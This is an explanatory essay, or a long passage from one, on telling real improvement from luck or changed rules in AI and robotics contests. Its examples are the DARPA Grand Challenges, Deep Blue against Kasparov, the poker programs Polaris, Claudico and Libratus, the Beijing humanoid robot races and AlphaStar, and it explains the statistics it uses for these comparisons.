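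The best evidence comes from Princeton University's Prospect Eleven, which came 19th in 2005 after stopping at 9.6 miles. As PAVE's *2005 Grand Challenge* explains, its software never fully deleted obstacles the vehicle had already passed, and thousands of them eventually overwhelmed the computers. The team fixed the bug by changing one line of code in three places and went back to the desert. Prospect Eleven then drove most of the 2005 course by itself, including Beer Bottle Pass at night. It also covered the whole 2004 course, including Daggett, in a similar way.

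Once repaired, a car from near the bottom of the 2005 standings could handle the stretch that had stopped the four best vehicles of 2004, which makes it hard to attribute the reversal to an easier route. However, this is the team's own account, and a person steered around mud and ruts on these drives, which the race rules would have forbidden.

The Princeton bug violates the constant-rate model in another way, because the risk of failure grew with every mile driven. The 9.6 miles were the car's longest continuous drive up to then, so the team had never run it long enough to encounter the problem. Other failures had little to do with distance or terrain. Louisiana's CajunBot did not restart after a long pause at mile 17, according to the team's paper *CajunBot*. Team DAD stopped at mile 26, and a team member blamed a loose wire, according to Popular Science's *Live Reports from the 2005 Darpa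 Grand Challenge* (2005).

The qualifying rounds suggest a much smaller improvement than the races. In 2004, eight of 21 teams completed a test course of about 1.4 miles. In 2005, only 11 of 43 completed their first run on a 2.5-mile course, and 21 completed the fourth run about a week later. For the first run, the formula gives less than two miles between failures. But the 2005 course packed a narrow gate, parked cars, hay bales and a tunnel that blocked satellite signals into 2.5 miles, and the weaker half of the field did not qualify for the desert race. A failure rate depends on the vehicles and the route, so the 27-fold improvement applies only to the vehicles and routes in the two races.

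### What the teams improved

DARPA judged that all the vehicles in the 2005 race were mechanically capable of finishing, and the contest was largely a test of software. Sandstorm's failures in 2004 support this view. Its sensors detected all three fence posts, but the planning software did not steer around them. At the hairpin, a sharp angle in the team's pre-planned route triggered a filter that discarded the laser data, although the data showed the road fairly well. Sandstorm then followed satellite positioning alone and cut the corner by up to two metres, and a wheel slipped off the edge.

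The Red Team addressed that weakness in its preparation for 2005. Its software turned every angle in DARPA's route file into a curve and calculated a safe speed for it, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. Thirteen route editors then adjusted the result in the two hours before the start, using satellite images and laser scans from nearly 3,000 miles of reconnaissance driving. The rules allowed this, but it means Sandstorm's second place was partly the work of people who had studied the desert closely.

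Stanford relied more on what the car could work out as it drove. Stanley had five lasers on its roof, pointing down at the road ahead. The simplest way to use them is to mark an obstacle wherever two nearby laser points differ in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres. But the car pitches and rolls, and an error of less than half a degree in its estimate of its own tilt can make flat ground look like a wall. The simple method wrongly marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles, and swerving to avoid them would soon take the car off the road.

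Thrun and colleagues found that these errors grew with the time between the two laser readings. They replaced the fixed rule with a calculation of the probability of a real obstacle, which gave less weight to height differences between readings taken further apart in time. To tune the calculation's settings, they had a person drive the car only over clear ground. They labeled the strip under the car as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles. These labels were crude, since much of the ground beside the road was also flat, but they took almost no work to produce. A program then changed one setting at a time and kept the changes that made the calculation better match the labels.

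On separate test data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, a 6,300-fold reduction. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the program had not simply learned to ignore obstacles. Distance between failures improved by a much smaller factor, because once a team has nearly eliminated one cause of failure, the remaining causes limit how far the vehicle can go.

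Stanley still had one such cause of failure on race day. Its laser data stalled 17 times early in the race, nearly always between miles 22 and 35, and phantom obstacles appeared in its map. It swerved significantly four times, once onto a bank beside the road and once on an open lake bed, but the ground there was drivable and no harm followed. In Beer Bottle Pass, Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving 66 centimetres further left would have been fatal in many places. The laser data stalled once more at mile 120.66, with no visible effect. The winner was very reliable by the standards of 2004, but it was also somewhat lucky in where its faults appeared. It could not drive in traffic at all, and driverless taxis were still a long way off.

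Extensive testing mattered as much as any single method. Stanford had a complete working prototype nearly a year before the 2005 race, practised on the 2004 course, and logged more than 1,200 miles of autonomous driving. Although Stanford had not entered the 2004 race, the team learned from it what kind of terrain and speed to prepare for.

The larger prize's contribution is harder to judge. Applications rose from 106 to 195, and 160 of the 195 came from new teams. DARPA credits the competition the prize created, but $1 million had already been on offer in 2004, and the returning teams also had 19 more months to work. The wider field did affect the results, since neither Stanford, whose team formed in July 2004, nor the Gray Team had been among the 15 qualifiers for the first race. Without those two, three vehicles would have finished, two of them within the time limit, and the Red Team would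 have won with the same Humvee that had got stuck at mile 7.4 in the first race.

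## Telling skill from luck in chess and poker matches

The vehicles in the 2005 desert race drove so much farther than those of 2004 that luck could not explain the difference. It is usually harder to tell skill from luck in a match, because chance affects every game and most matches are short. A side can lose one year and win the next without having improved. Deep Blue's two matches against Garry Kasparov, the most famous reversal in AI, lasted six games each.

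### From a match score to a rating difference

Under the Elo formula, if one player is rated d points above another, that player's expected share of the points in each game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players expect 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the share to 64%, and a lead of 200 raises it to 76%.

The formula can also convert a match score into a rating difference. If a player's share of the points is s, the implied difference is 400 × log10(s/(1 − s)). In 1996 Deep Blue scored 2 points out of 6, which puts it 120 points below Kasparov. In 1997 it scored 3½ out of 6, which puts it 58 points above him. Taken at face value, these results mean the machine gained almost 180 points in 15 months, so the 1997 version would be expected to score about 74% of the points against the 1996 version.

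Six games are too few to support a figure that exact. Five of the twelve games in the two matches were draws. If two equal players draw that often, the result of one game typically differs from the average by 0.38 points, and the total for six games by 0.38 × √6, or a little over 0.9. The 95% range extends about twice that far, so a six-game score is uncertain by nearly two points either way. The 1996 result is therefore compatible with Deep Blue being anywhere from roughly 360 rating points below Kasparov to 120 above, and the 1997 result with anywhere from about 160 below to 280 above.

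If Deep Blue did not improve between the matches, its combined score of 5½ out of 12 implies that it was 29 rating points weaker than Kasparov in both. Its expected score would then be 2¾ points per match. Its actual scores were each three quarters of a point away from that, an ordinary amount of luck. A machine of unchanged strength would beat its earlier score by a point and a half or more about one time in six.

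The reversal also depended on a single game. AI Impacts notes that Deep Blue took the rematch by winning game six. The score before that game was 2½ each, so a draw would have tied the match and a win for Kasparov would have prevented the reversal.

These calculations treat the games as independent and each side's strength as fixed, which is doubtful here. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the builders' own account of the machine, reports that the 1996 match was tied 2–2 after four games. Kasparov then won the last two. He may have worked out how to play against the machine, or he may just have won two in a row, as strong players often do.

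With the same percentage scores, each match would have needed about 18 games for the difference to pass the usual 5% test.

### What IBM changed between the matches

The builders' paper is better evidence of improvement than the scores. The 1996 machine had 216 special-purpose chess chips, each examining between 1.6 and 2 million positions per second. The 1997 machine had 480 chips, each examining 2 to 2.5 million. The chips could not all work at full efficiency together, so the speed of the whole system rose less than the chips' combined speed, from 50–100 million positions per second to an average of 126 million in the longer searches of the rematch.

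Campbell and colleagues judged the machine's searching ability acceptable after 1996 and spent the vast majority of their time on its evaluation function, the part that estimates how good a position is. The function grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, covering areas such as king safety and pawn structure. Several of the new features addressed faults the team had seen in the 1996 games or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team also built software to tune the weight of each feature. Campbell later told AI Business, for *25 Years Ago Today*, that Kasparov "wasn't able to use the same tricks he used in 1996".

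A smaller version of Deep Blue, Deep Blue Jr., played practice matches under tournament conditions. Before the 1996 match it scored 2½ out of 6 against three grandmasters, including a 2–0 loss to Benjamin. Before the rematch it scored 3 out of 4 against two others. These scores are consistent with improvement, but they cover only ten games, and the opponents were different in each set.

All this work probably made Deep Blue stronger, but the results of the two matches don't show by how much. Nobody can convert 264 extra chips and 1,600 extra features into rating points, and the full machine played no other matches that would help.

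### How match length sharpens a small edge

Luck matters less in a longer match because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in an average, shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so playing four times as many games cuts it in half.

In the table below, a program improves from winning 45% of its games against a fixed opponent to winning 55%. For simplicity, there are no draws.

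| Games in the match | Chance of winning the match at 45% per game | Chance at 55% per game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 7 | 39% | 61% |
| 25 | 31% | 69% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |
| 401 | 2% | 98% |
| 1,001 | Less than 0.1% | More than 99.9% |

The improvement is about 70 Elo points in every row. It often doesn't change who wins a seven-game match, but over 1,001 games it turns an almost certain loss into an almost certain win.

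This is another threshold effect, and a longer match makes it stronger. If a program loses a 1,001-game match and wins the next one, an observer can conclude that it improved, but not that it improved a great deal unless the margin also changed a great deal.

### Why poker needs so many hands

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and shares up to five public ones. Players bet before any public cards appear and again after each stage of the deal. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of each bet. In no-limit, a player can bet any amount up to everything they have. All the matches described here were "heads-up", meaning between two players.

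The better player often loses a hand because the opponent has better cards. White and Bowling (2009), in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, put the standard deviation of a player's winnings on one hand at about $6 in a limit game with bets of $1 and $2. Researchers typically want to know a player's average winnings per hand to within 5 cents, which takes more than 50,000 hands.

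Results vary even more in no-limit poker. They are usually given in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand in simulated no-limit games. Professionals regard an advantage of 9 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.09 per hand, as huge, but the standard deviation is more than 140 times the per-hand advantage. In chess, the standard deviation for one game is only about five times the edge that Deep Blue's 1997 score implies. In no-limit poker, even an advantage as large as 9 big blinds per 100 hands takes about 80,000 hands to distinguish from chance at the 95% level.

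Organisers can reduce the luck by dealing hands in duplicate. Two people play the computer in separate rooms, and each gets the cards that the computer gets in the other room. In an example from Ganzfried's (2015) *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, one player holds aces against the computer's kings and wins $5,000, while the player's partner holds the kings against the computer's aces and loses $10,000. Both sides have then played both hands, and the computer is $5,000 ahead, although the first result alone suggests that the human outplayed it.

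Duplicate dealing doesn't remove all the luck. Good players vary their play at random so that opponents can't read them, and the same cards can lead to a small pot in one room and an enormous one in the other.

A statistical correction can remove more of the luck. Each time a card appears, a formula estimates the hand's new value, compares it with the average over all the cards that might have appeared, and subtracts the difference as luck. These differences average zero, so the correction favours neither side in the long run. The AIVAT method of Burch and colleagues also corrects for the program's own random choices. It cut the standard deviation in their no-limit tests by about two thirds, so reaching the same conclusion takes roughly a tenth as many hands.

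But analysts can misuse AIVAT. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took 10,000 hands involving Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, and tuned the formula after seeing the results. One version showed all 14 players winning more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. Other versions could make the same player a statistically significant winner or loser. Analysts therefore have to choose the formula before they see the data. Used properly, AIVAT can overturn the raw result. Pluribus lost chips over its hands against professionals, but AIVAT showed that it was the stronger player.

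### Polaris in 2007 and 2008

In July 2007, the University of Alberta's program Polaris played limit hold'em in Vancouver against two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. The professionals won two of the four sessions, lost one and drew one. They finished $395 ahead over 3,990 hands, according to the university's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*. The big blind was $10, so they won about one big blind per 100 hands. The university found no statistically significant difference in skill, and its later analysis suggested that Polaris may have made slightly better decisions.

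A year later an improved Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one against a team from the poker-coaching site Stoxpoker. The money totals in the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* add up to a $195,000 win for the program, or 195 big blinds. Each match paired two people who played 500 hands each, so the program won a little over three big blinds per 100 hands across about 6,000 hands.

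The third live match shows how much luck the duplicate format had to cancel. Mark Newhouse won $251,500 from Polaris, while his partner IJay Palansky lost $307,500 with the opposite cards, so Polaris came out $56,000 ahead. The scoring also added some luck, since a margin of up to $25,000 counted as a draw and one of the two human wins was by $25,500.

The university's results page gives no significance test for the 2008 match, but a rough one is possible. White and Bowling tested formulas that correct for luck, and the best ones cut the standard deviation to about 2.2 big blinds per hand. If duplicate dealing removed as much luck, which is probably a generous assumption, chance would still typically move a 6,000-hand total by about 170 big blinds. Polaris won by 195. Equal players would produce a margin at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

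Polaris lost the first match and won the second, but neither match shows who was better. As with Deep Blue, the developers' description of the program is more persuasive evidence of improvement than the score. In *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008), Michael Bowling, who helped to supervise the project, said that the new version could recognise which common strategy a person was using and switch its own to counter it.

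### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

The first no-limit hold'em match between people and a computer took place in April and May 2015 at a casino in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of four leading specialists, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. The match used duplicate dealing, and the people won by 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands. The big blind was 100 chips, so their margin was 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Ganzfried, one of Claudico's three creators, reports that this margin was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level. If the two sides were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would occur between 5% and 10% of the time.

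The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a "statistical tie". Tuomas Sandholm, who directed Claudico's development and organised the match, said that even a tie with such players was a tremendous achievement. According to *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015), he also said the margin was less than 0.5% of the $170 million in play money the two sides bet. Polk said, "I wouldn't say that's a tie", and thought the people had the edge.

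Polk had the better argument, because a result that misses the 95% level is not evidence that the sides are equal. The significance levels that Ganzfried reports imply a 95% range for the human advantage that runs from about zero, or slightly below, to between 18 and 20 big blinds per 100 hands. That range extends from a tie to crushing human superiority, and the best single estimate is still 9.16.

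Sandholm's percentage is irrelevant because the total amount bet depends on the size of the pots, not on who played better. A comparison with other matches is more useful. Ganzfried mentions that Kim had beaten another specialist, Nick Frame, by 13.87 big blinds per 100 hands over 15,000 hands. If luck affected that match about as much as it did the simulations by Burch and colleagues, Kim's win would also fail the 95% test, but few poker players would call it a tie. Ganzfried described the 2015 result as "a relatively decisive win for the humans".

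The university was right that the evidence was weaker than it looked from the chip count. Li won 529,033 chips, and he and Kim, his partner in the duplicate format, supplied 82% of the human total. Polk and Les, the other pair, together won only about 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands. Claudico also changed during the match, as a supercomputer kept refining its strategy and the developers removed some of its very large bets partway through. Polk was 400,368 chips ahead after the first week and finished with little more than half of that.

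AIVAT came too late for this match. A correction as good as the one Burch and colleagues tested would have narrowed the uncertainty in Claudico's result from about ±9 or 10 big blinds per 100 hands to about ±3, which would probably have ended the argument.

### What Libratus did differently

In January 2017, Carnegie Mellon's new program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Les, Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. It finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Brown and Sandholm (2017) give the margin as 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that equally skilled sides would produce such a result about twice in 10,000 matches. Libratus also beat each of the four players individually.

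| Match | Hands | Program's result in money or chips | Big blinds per 100 hands | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 (limit) | 3,990 | −$395 | −1.0 | Not significant |
| Polaris, 2008 (limit) | About 6,000 | +$195,000 | +3.3 | No test on the results page |
| Claudico, 2015 (no-limit) | 80,000 | −732,713 | −9.2 | At 90%, not at 95% |
| Libratus, 2017 (no-limit) | 120,000 | +1,766,250 | +14.7 | p = 0.0002 |

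The p-value assumes that the hands were independent. Brown and Sandholm caution that both sides adapted during the match, so they offer the figure only as a guide to how much luck the game involves.

Claudico's main weakness had been unexpected bet sizes. No-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to calculate, so Claudico's developers solved a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of the nearest sizes in the simplified game. If someone bet a fifth of the pot and the nearest sizes were nothing and a quarter of the pot, then one time in six Claudico acted as if there had been no bet. These errors accumulated over a hand. In one case Claudico folded after committing almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips because it calculated that it had committed only about 7,000. It needed about a 25% chance of winning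 to justify staying in, and it had about 33% against its opponent's hand.

Claudico recalculated its strategy during play, but only in the last betting round. Polk told Ganzfried that this was the strongest part of its game. Libratus used this method much more.

Before the match, Libratus computed a "blueprint" strategy by playing against itself. For each action, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better it would have done by choosing that action. It chose actions with high regret more often. Over many games, the average of its choices approaches a strategy that is hard for any opponent to exploit. The blueprint was detailed for the first two betting rounds but coarse after that. In the final round, for example, it sorted 2.4 billion card combinations into 1.25 million groups and treated all hands in a group alike.

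During play, Libratus replaced the coarse part of the blueprint. When a hand reached the third betting round, or earlier if little betting remained, the program built and solved a more detailed model of the rest of the hand. If its opponent then bet an amount that was not in the model, Libratus added that exact amount and solved the rest of the hand again instead of rounding the bet.

In poker it is risky to solve part of a hand in isolation. How often a player should bluff with weak cards depends on what they would do with strong ones, and on how both sides would have played in situations that never arose. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent was following the blueprint, so an opponent could exploit them by playing differently. Libratus mostly used a safer method, in which its calculation gave the opponent the option of leaving the hand and taking the payoff that the blueprint predicted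 for their cards. This kept a new strategy from gaining against some of the cards the opponent might hold by losing much more against others.

Brown and Sandholm tested this on three poker games small enough to measure exactly how much a perfect opponent could win. The older method sometimes helped, but in one game it let a perfect opponent win almost ten times as much as when the program did no fresh calculation. The safer method helped in all three games. In another small game, calculating a reply to an unexpected bet instead of rounding the bet reduced a perfect opponent's winnings from 146.5 big blinds per 100 hands to 11.9.

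Libratus repaired its blueprint overnight. In the early betting rounds it still rounded unusual bets to sizes it knew, and the professionals looked for sizes it handled badly. After each day's play, the program picked three opening-round bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that were far from any size it knew. It calculated proper replies to them and added those that were ready by morning, so a player who found a gap could profit from it for only a short time. Libratus used its opponents' bets to find its own weak points and made little attempt to learn and exploit the habits of particular players.

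Matches against Baby Tartanian8, the same group's earlier program and the winner of the 2016 computer poker competition, suggest which of these parts mattered most. The blueprint alone lost by 0.8 ± 1.5 big blinds per 100 hands, while the version with full recalculation during play won by 6.3 ± 2.8. Recalculating during play therefore accounted for most of the advantage over other programs. The overnight repairs are harder to assess because they were made in response to people who were searching for weaknesses.

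### When a reversal is evidence of changed skill

A reversal between two matches is good evidence of changed skill if the average result per game changed by more than about twice the standard error of that change, and if the opponents and conditions were comparable. The standard error of the change is √(a²/m + b²/n), where a and b are the standard deviations of a single game's result in the two matches, and m and n are the numbers of games.

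| Reversal | Change in average result | Standard error of the change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1996 to 1997 | 25 percentage points per game | About 22 | 1.1 |
| Polaris, 2007 to 2008 | 4.2 big blinds per 100 hands | About 4.5, on the generous assumption above | 0.9 |
| Claudico to Libratus, 2015 to 2017 | 23.9 big blinds per 100 hands | About 6.5, from the published significance levels | 3.7 |

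The rule tests whether two match results differ from each other, not whether either differs from a tie. Claudico's loss was not statistically significant at the 95% level, but the change from that loss to Libratus's win easily passes the test. If the ratio is below two, skill may still have improved, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the builders' account of Deep Blue's upgrade.

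The condition about opponents matters for Libratus too. Li and Polk, the biggest winners of 2015, did not play in 2017. Claudico had been almost level against Kim and Les, who did, finishing 9,991 chips ahead over 40,000 hands. With those hands as the baseline, the improvement is about 14.5 big blinds per 100 hands instead of 23.9, and the ratio drops to just under two. This baseline is also less reliable, because Kim and Les had each shared cards with a partner who did not return, so the duplicate format no longer cancels their luck. The win over Baby Tartanian8 doesn't depend on which humans played, and it shows that Libratus was stronger than the best program of the year before.

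## Checking whether the contest itself changed in robot running and StarCraft

Claudico and Libratus faced different line-ups of professionals, but they played the same game in the same format. Contests for newer technology are rarely so stable. Between the first and second Beijing half-marathons for humanoid robots, the organiser changed the rules on human help, batteries and scoring, and the field grew fivefold. The winning time fell by more than two thirds, and changes to the contest, rather than better robots, could in principle account for some of that drop.

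### Two half-marathons, a year apart

On 19 April 2025, 20 teams started a 21.0975 km robot race. Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. A year later, a robot from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, called Lightning or, in some reports, Flash, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

The distance was the same, so the times correspond to average speeds of 7.9 and 25.1 km/h, a 3.2-fold increase. Jacob Kiplimo's human record of 57:20 is an average of 22.1 km/h. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) also reports that Zhao Haijie won the human race on the same route that morning in 1:07:47.

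Luck can't explain this gap. Honor's robots took the first three places, with the second and third finishing in about 51 and 53 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Another Lightning robot, under remote control, finished in 48:19.

The number of finishers is harder to interpret. Six robots finished in 2025, and *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026) reports that 47 of 102 teams finished in 2026. Most of that increase came from the larger field. The share of teams that finished rose only from 30% to 46%, and with 20 teams in the first race, chance could produce a change of that size.

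But the 2025 finishers were allowed far more time. The trade site Humanoid.guide lists times from 2:40:42 to 5:27:19, although the organiser had announced a cut-off of about three and a half hours. Only two of the six finishers beat 3:40, the cut-off for 2026. If the organiser enforced that limit in 2026, the share of entrants finishing within it rose from 10% to 46%, well beyond what chance would explain, and the extra time allowed in 2025 had hidden part of the progress.

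### What the organiser changed

In 2025, engineers could steer a robot remotely, have it follow someone, or let it run by itself, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025). Aid stations supplied batteries and tools, and support vehicles patrolled the route to help with repairs. Du (2025) writes in *World's first humanoid robot half-marathon held in Beijing* that each team had three human operators. Li Xundian, Tao Mingyang and Chen Zishuai (2026) write in *以竞赛带动创新，从实验走向实战* that hardly any team chose full autonomy.

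Accounts of the 2025 penalties conflict. Du says that each battery change cost ten minutes. The Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town* (2025) says that the ten-minute penalty applied to each replacement of a robot, and that teams could change batteries. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2025) reports a penalty for robots that did not change their batteries at the supply station. The organiser's version is probably right. The difference matters because six battery changes at ten minutes each would have added an hour to a robot's result.

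For 2026 the organiser wanted robots to run without help. An autonomous robot's result was its running time plus penalties, while a remote-controlled robot's running time was multiplied by 1.2 before penalties were added (Sun, 2025, *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*). Operators had to stay in their vehicles unless they had no alternative, and nobody could run beside the robots. People could intervene with an autonomous robot in only four kinds of situation (Li Wenyao, 2026). The organiser also increased the penalties for battery changes and replacement robots (Yang, 2025, *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon*). A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded every violation and battery change (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026, *Who is Winner?*).

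Some changes helped the robots. The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) promised each team its own assistant, whose services included mapping the course. It also promised the winner industrial orders worth more than 1 million yuan. The first prize in 2025 had been 5,000 yuan.

| Condition | 2025 | 2026 | Likely effect on the winning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Nanhaizi Park to Tongming Lake | Same distance, roughly the reverse direction | Small, direction unclear |
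| Control | Remote, following a person, or autonomous | Remote or autonomous | Slower |
| Human helpers | Could run alongside | In vehicles, with few reasons to step in | Slower |
| Weighting of times | None announced | Remote-controlled times × 1.2 | None on the autonomous winner's time |
| Battery changes | Allowed | Allowed, with stricter penalties | Slower |
| Replacement robots | Ten minutes each | Stricter penalties | Slower |
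| Preparation | Aid stations and repair vehicles during the race | Course mapping and training camps as well | Faster |
| Field | 20 teams | 102 teams, 26 brands, over 300 robots | Faster |
| Reward for winning | 5,000 yuan | Orders worth over 1 million yuan | Faster, by attracting money and effort |

### How much of the gain the conditions can explain

Four of the nine changes made a fast time harder, so they can't account for any of the gain. The weighting decided which robot became champion but didn't change the winner's time. The weighting raised the remote-controlled Lightning's time from 48:19 to 57:59, which put it behind three autonomous robots of the same model. Lightning would have had to run 42:02 to match the champion.

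Those two Lightnings also give a rough estimate of how much self-navigation slows a robot. The autonomous one took about 4% longer than the remote-controlled one on the same course on the same day. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from one pair of runs by two different teams, and there was at least one accident. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the winner hit a barricade and fell in the last stretch, and that people helped it up. Several robots in the race were named Lightning, so a different one may have fallen. Whichever robot it was, a difference of a few percent is far smaller than a threefold gain in speed.

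Battery changes could matter more. Xing Boyang, technical director of a Shanghai robot company, told Wang Haonan (2026, *加速奔跑的，不只是机器人*) that his team used to need five or six battery changes in a half-marathon. Each took three or four minutes, and the robot had to restart. In 2026 a change took ten seconds and the robot stayed on. If Tiangong Ultra lost 24 minutes to battery changes in 2025, the top of Xing's range, it averaged 9.3 km/h while moving, compared with 7.9 km/h including stops. That correction is modest, and it's debatable whether to make it at all, because the faster changes came from the engineers' work rather than from the organiser.

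The old champion's top speed puts a firmer limit on how much better conditions could have helped it. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025), that speed had doubled from 6 km/h, so it was about 12 km/h. At 12 km/h, a half-marathon without stops, falls or penalties takes 1 hour and 45 minutes. Perfect conditions could therefore have made the 2025 winner at most about 1.5 times faster, and the 2026 winner was more than twice as fast as that.

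The larger field is different because it brought in the winning robot. Honor had designed its own machine, with legs about 95 cm long and a liquid-cooling system that drew on its experience with phones. Comparing the two winners therefore mixes one team's progress with the arrival of another team.

Comparing Tiangong Ultra's results in 2025 and 2026 separates these effects. The Beijing centre returned in 2026 with a new version that ran without human help and took about 1 hour and 15 minutes, according to Li Xundian and colleagues. Its average speed was 16.9 km/h, which was 2.1 times the old robot's 2025 average and well above the old robot's top speed. Lightning's average speed was 1.5 times that of the new Tiangong. In proportional terms, the Beijing centre made about two thirds of the gain in winning speed in one year, and a newcomer made the rest. The new Tiangong would have beaten the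 fastest woman in that day's human race, who took 1:18:06, but not the fastest man.

This was largely a gain in engineering. Xing's team combined water and air cooling, which lowered the temperature of the robot's main joints from 70–80°C to 60°C. The roboticist Alan Fern, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, thinks the result reflects the state of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any significant scientific advance. He has a point about speed, which depends on motors, joints and heat, but software improved too. The centre trained the new Tiangong in simulation, using more than 10,000 virtual robots that ran for a combined 27,300 hours, and the robot no longer needed a human pacer. Eighteen teams finished autonomously in 2026. About 38% of the entrants were autonomous, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026), so autonomous robots finished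 about as often as remote-controlled ones.

### The robot games of August 2025 and August 2026

Beijing also holds an athletics meeting for robots, the World Humanoid Robot Games. Both editions took place in the same skating hall. The distances are short, and the World Humanoid Robot Games organizing committee's *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025) banned battery changes during the individual flat races, so stops and replacements confuse the comparison much less than in the half-marathon. These are the best times in Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026):

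| Event | 2025 | 2026 | Average speed in km/h | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 16.7 to 41.7 | 2.5 times |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 16.4 to 37.7 | 2.3 times |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 13.7 to 38.1 | 2.8 times |

The gains are close to the factor of two or more that remained in the half-marathon after a generous allowance for conditions. This makes it even less likely that an easier road race produced the result.

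The rules differed between 2025 and 2026, though. In the 2025 sprint final, two remote-controlled Unitree H1 robots raced two autonomous Tiangong Ultras (Yu, 2025, *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*). The rules multiplied autonomous times by 0.8. If 21.50 seconds is the adjusted time, the robot took 26.9 seconds, and speed increased 3.1-fold over the year instead of 2.5-fold. The 100 metres became fully autonomous in 2026 (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026), so times no longer needed adjusting for the type of control.

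The 1,500 metres does not have this uncertainty. Unitree steered its 2025 winner by remote control, and the rules did not adjust remote-controlled times. The company's founder, Wang Xingxing, gave the robot's average speed as about 3.8 metres per second, according to Yicai's *Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'*. That speed matches the published time of 6:34.40, so this was the robot's actual running time.

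Specialised design accounts for some of the improvement. Scott Walter, a robotics analyst, told Live Science (*Faster than Usain Bolt?*, 2026) that builders had removed many joints from the arms, hips and ankles, and left off the hands. The fastest robots could not stop without crashing. The 2025 rule book required a torso, arms and two legs but did not mention hands, so builders could apparently have left them off in the first year too. It makes sense to count the specialised design as the builders' choice rather than a change in the contest, though whether such a robot is useful for anything else is a separate question.

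The relay shows how a stricter task can hide progress in running speed. In 2025 a handover counted if the two robots overlapped anywhere within the exchange zone. In 2026 the robots apparently had to pass a baton, and Tiangong was the only team to finish, in 4:11.44. Four runs at Tiangong's best sprint speed would take 35 seconds.

### AlphaStar's ten wins and one loss

In StarCraft II, by contrast, the AI won first and then lost. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten games out of ten in December 2018, five each against the professionals TLO and MaNa. DeepMind announced the wins in January 2019. On the same day, MaNa beat a new version of the system in a live game, although AlphaStar had not become worse at StarCraft in the month since its wins.

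The most obvious change was in how much of the map AlphaStar could view at one time. A StarCraft map is much larger than the screen, so a person has to keep moving the camera and can't watch two distant fights at once. In the December games, AlphaStar received information about everything its units could see anywhere on the map, so it could direct fights in several places without having to move a camera. For the live game, DeepMind used a version that had to move a camera as people do.

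AlphaStar also had an advantage in speed. Its average of about 280 actions per minute was lower than the professionals', but this comparison is misleading because many human clicks have little effect, while AlphaStar could issue short bursts of very fast and precise commands during a fight. Korzekwa (2020) of AI Impacts points out that, in general, the system compares less well with people if it may not give commands faster than they can. OpenAI's Dota 2 matches should be interpreted with similar care because they used a restricted version of the game.

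TLO normally played Zerg, one of the game's three races, but had to play Protoss against AlphaStar. MaNa specialized in Protoss and was apparently 13th in the 2018 championship circuit, according to Korzekwa, so his five losses are much stronger evidence than TLO's. The professionals also faced a different trained version of AlphaStar in each December game, so a weakness they found in one game might not exist in the next. By January, MaNa had seen how the system tended to play. In the live game, he repeatedly sent a small force to harass its base, and AlphaStar kept pulling its army back to defend.

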